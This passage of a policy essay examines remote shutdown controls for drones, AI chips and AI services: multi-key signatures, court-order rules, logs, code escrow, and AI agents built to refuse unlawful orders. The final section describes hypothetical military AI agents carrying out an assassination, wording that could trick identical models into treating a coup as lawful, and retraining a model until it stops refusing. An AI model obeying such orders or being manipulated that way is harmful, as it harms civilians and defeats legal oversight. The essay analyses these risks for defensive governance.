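To be safe, a stop command would have to do nothing except stop the equipment. Viasat's modems stayed broken because the attacker's commands could write to their memory. If the attacker could only have sent a stop command that didn't change the memory and expired after three days unless repeated, the modems would have recovered on their own after Viasat removed the attacker.

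The main drawback is slower repairs. A vendor that can push software directly can fix a security flaw overnight, whereas an owner who has to test and install each update may need weeks to fix 300 drones. If a stop lapses after a set time, an abusive government also knows how long it has to wait, provided it can keep the vendor from repeating the command.

### Several key holders

A vendor can divide the power to stop equipment among several people or organisations. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) describes threshold signatures, which prevent one insider from signing for a whole organisation. Each holder has a share of the secret key, and a valid signature requires a set number of shares, say three of five. Alternatively, the device can store five public keys and count how many valid signatures an order carries.

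*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of a rule, designed for halting AI agents, that requires a minimum number of signatures on each order. In each test of orders with too few signatures, the software rejected all 1,000. It also detected attempts to count one person's key twice. Computers can count signatures reliably, but they cannot determine whether three signatures represent three independent decisions.

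Requiring any three of five keyholders to act together to stop a fleet can make wrongful shutdowns less likely and justified ones more likely than leaving the decision to one person. Suppose a single keyholder has a 10% chance of losing control of the key to an intruder or a bully who stops the fleet wrongly, and a 70% chance of stopping it when a shutdown is justified. If five keyholders each have the same chances, independently of one another, the chance that at least three lose control of their keys is about 0.9%, and the chance that at least three agree to a justified shutdown is about 84%.

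The second improvement depends on the holders being fairly brave. If each had only a 40% chance of acting when a shutdown was justified, the chance that at least three of the five would act would fall to 32%, below the 40% for a single holder. Vendors have rarely cut off powerful customers, so 40% may be more realistic than 70%.

The number of holders who must agree also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips that run only with outside permission. In one version, a licence from any one of several major states keeps a chip running, so the chip stops only if they all refuse. With five states and the 10% and 70% figures, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 0.001%, but a justified shutdown succeeds only 17% of the time.

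If all five states must renew the licence, any one of them can stop the chip. A shutdown is then nearly certain when it is justified, but the chance of a wrongful one rises to 41%. Aarne and Petrie worry that this rule could enable blackmail. One state could demand concessions for its signature. A state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could also refuse to sign for anyone else's, leaving only its own running. The same could happen with drones.

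### One government and five keys

The gain from having five holders disappears if one government can coerce them all. If there is a 10% chance that it forces them to ground another country's fleet, the risk of a wrongful shutdown is back to at least 10%. If the fleet is its own, the government can order all five to leave the drones flying, which reduces the chance of a justified shutdown to zero.

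Five keys can also share a technical weakness. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that requiring several signatures prevents one person from acting alone only if no administrative path bypasses the rule. A designer would have to close paths like Viasat's management network. Five holders who kept their keys with the same cloud company would create another such path.

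Spreading the holders across countries helps, but less than one might hope. In the table, a government fully controls some of the five holders, and the others keep their independent 10% and 70% chances.

| Holders the government controls | Chance that it can wrongly stop another country's fleet | Chance that the remaining holders can stop its own fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 84% |
| One | 5% | 65% |
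| Two | 27% | 34% |
| Three | 100% | 0% |

Someone who controls one key holder can do limited damage, but most of the benefit is lost if they control two. Where a holder is based does not reliably show who controls it. The Dutch company ProcoliX gave up its work for the International Criminal Court amid fears of American sanctions, and the same fears might make a Dutch key holder give way.

A powerful state probably would not buy weapons on these terms. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block decisions about AI chips, because the others might otherwise agree to throttle the chips that one country uses most. If a state could also block a shutdown of its own army, the switch would never stop that army. The European Union is trying to depend less on foreign providers. In June 2026 it proposed a cloud law with standards for sensitive government work that no American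 provider can legally meet, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026).

A small state that already depends on one supplier has more reason to accept shared control. If the US government alone can disable the state's drones, requiring three of five keyholders to agree, one of them the state's own supreme court, would make the state safer from US interference. It would also give the country some protection against its own generals, provided they could not seize the court's key and two others. But the supplier would have to give up its sole control, and may prefer not to sell.

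### Court orders and notice

American lawyers have argued for decades over when a vendor may remotely disable business software. The American Law Institute, a law-reform organisation, approved principles on the subject in May 2009 (Hillman 2010, *Contract Law in Context*). *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* explains that a vendor must state the power conspicuously in the contract, warn the customer, allow time to correct the breach and then obtain a court order. The vendor may not use the power against consumers at all. The principles are not law unless a court adopts them.

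Vendors selling to large companies objected that the rules were burdensome and interfered with freedom of contract. They also objected that a customer could keep misusing the software while the vendor waited. Users answered that a wrongful shutdown could cripple a business. They also worried that a "back door" kept open for the vendor would let in attackers, as Viasat's management network later did.

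The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* does not require a vendor to get a court order before a remote shutdown. The customer must have agreed separately to remote disabling and named a person to receive warnings. The vendor must tell that person what the alleged breach is and wait 45 days, during which the customer can ask a judge to forbid the shutdown. The model act behind the statute originally gave only 15 days, according to ACC, an association of company lawyers.

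These rules would work well in a dispute over an unpaid bill, because an army would have 45 days to pay, sue or find another supplier. They would also prevent a chief executive from cutting off a customer on impulse. But officers could complete a coup long before the 45 days ran out. Court orders can also be slow. In Anthropic's case against the American government, the first injunction took 27 days.

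Virginia also forbids a shutdown, even after proper notice, if the vendor has reason to know that it would seriously harm public health or safety. This rule would stop a vendor from disabling a city's air defences over a contract dispute. However, the statute makes no exception for a shutdown that prevents greater harm, such as grounding drones that are firing on a crowd.

Another gap in the American Law Institute's principles is that they would not cover a hosted AI model, because a vendor that refuses access to software on its own system is not "disabling" it. Vendors can cut off such services faster than almost anything else, and customers most need a judge when a cutoff can happen that quickly.

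A legislature could let vendors shut down armed equipment at once but require them to go before a judge within 48 hours, with the equipment restarting unless the judge approved the shutdown. This rule would have limited October's unexplained restriction on Ukraine's Starshield terminals to two days instead of ten. Two days is still long enough to lose a battle, so the vendor should also have to pay for any shutdown the judge rejects.

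Someone would have to choose the court. A judge in the user's country may answer to the people who have just seized power. A judge in the vendor's country is safer from them but may know little about events abroad and be reluctant to rule against that country's foreign policy.

### Logs and named officials

A log of every remote command and who signed it would make it harder to deny responsibility. The vendor can add to each entry a number calculated from the previous entry, so that anyone with an earlier copy of the log can detect a deletion. *The Native-Signature Boundary* notes that collecting several signatures also reveals who approved an order, as long as nobody can bypass the process.

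A log would probably have shown which SpaceX employee entered the Starshield speed limit. It would not have recorded any call from the White House unless the rules also required the caller to sign. Publishing the entries immediately would reveal to an enemy where a force had lost its communications, so the vendor could send them to the customer and an inspector at once and publish them a few months later. Logging hardly delays a justified shutdown, though whoever holds the power may hesitate to sign if the ruler will see their name.

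A contract can name the people who may suspend a service and the officer they must warn. This would prevent a chief executive from privately ordering an engineer to suspend it, and a government from leaving its supplier to take the blame. It might delay an urgent shutdown if the named official could not be reached or had been arrested, so the contract would need to name deputies, preferably in another city.

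Naming an office in the contract does not stop an engineer with access to the controls from issuing commands. The equipment should therefore accept only commands signed by that office. This is possible with a drone but harder with a satellite network, whose operator could withhold the signal.

### Software in escrow

A customer worried about losing support can ask the vendor to deposit its source code with a third party, an arrangement known as escrow. If the vendor stops providing updates for reasons listed in the contract, the third party releases the code and the customer can maintain the product itself.

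In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court ever forced it to suspend service. It also promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to put this commitment in its contracts with European governments. It is unclear whether a commitment about "cloud operations" would help a single sanctioned official who loses an email account, as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor did that year.

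Escrow protects against withheld updates and against a home government that uses the vendor to bully a customer. It helps little on the first day of a cut-off, because the customer still needs servers, engineers who understand the code and, for many devices, the signing key. It also creates another copy that could be stolen.

A contract that releases the code whenever the vendor stops service, for any reason, also weakens justified shutdowns, because a government cut off for shooting protesters would receive the code it needs to keep using the equipment. The contract could exclude suspensions for serious abuse, but a judge or arbitrator would then have to decide whether abuse had occurred, and an innocent customer would have to wait for the ruling. If the ruling wrongly released the code, nobody could take it back.

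### Legal limits inside the machine

All these proposals let someone outside a force decide whether to stop it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead want AI agents to refuse illegal orders themselves. They fear governments staffed by what they call "AI henchmen", which obey their superiors and take the law into account only when breaking it might get those superiors into trouble. In one of their examples, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers might refuse on principle or for fear of prison, but the threat of prison doesn't deter the agents.

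O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law bar AI agents from certain government roles unless they demonstrably follow the law. The agents would not need to obey every rule, because refusing to commit murder or violate the constitution matters far more than refusing to jaywalk.

An agent that can refuse unlawful orders has advantages over a vendor's veto. The agent receives the order, so nobody has to wait for a journalist to discover the abuse. It can also refuse without contacting a server. If a veto depends on a link to the vendor, a drone that stops when it loses the link can be disabled by enemy jamming, and one that keeps working lets its owner escape the veto by cutting the link. The agent's limits also come from laws passed by a legislature, which answers much of the objection to unelected executives making these decisions.

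But someone still has to decide what the law means. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might act on eccentric conclusions. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for agents to predict how a court would rule, though many questions about executive power never reach a court. They leave open whether an American agent could reject the president's interpretation of the law. If it could not, a president whose lawyers were willing to call a coup legal could still use the agent to carry it out.

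Courts could also gain too much power. If one judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government agent overnight, a mistake would spread to all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of any one judge, but it would take time, and the agents would need a rule to follow until the panel decided.

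Rules for choosing targets in war are much harder to write than a rule against firing on a parliament. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Cambridge meeting where participants discussed weapons that judge for themselves whether a target is lawful. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, and nobody knows how to reduce that judgement to a formula. A weapon that is too permissive kills civilians, while one that is too cautious may refuse a lawful target and leave the soldiers relying on it exposed.

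Existing laws may also permit too much, as Anthropic argued about surveillance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns more generally that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

Copies of one AI model are not independent in the way that soldiers are. If 300 drones run the same model and somebody finds wording that makes it classify a coup as lawful, all 300 will probably obey orders to take part. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, as independent key holders do, because the same deception would be less likely to work on all of them.

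A government could also retrain a model until it stopped refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only AI agents certified as law-following, and a statute requiring the government to use such chips. But a government that could coerce the issuer of the certificates could get agents certified that would break the law on its behalf. The issuer would therefore need the same protection as any other key holder. It should also be separate from the company that trains the model, since otherwise a government could get both an obedient model and the certificate to run it by coercing a single company.
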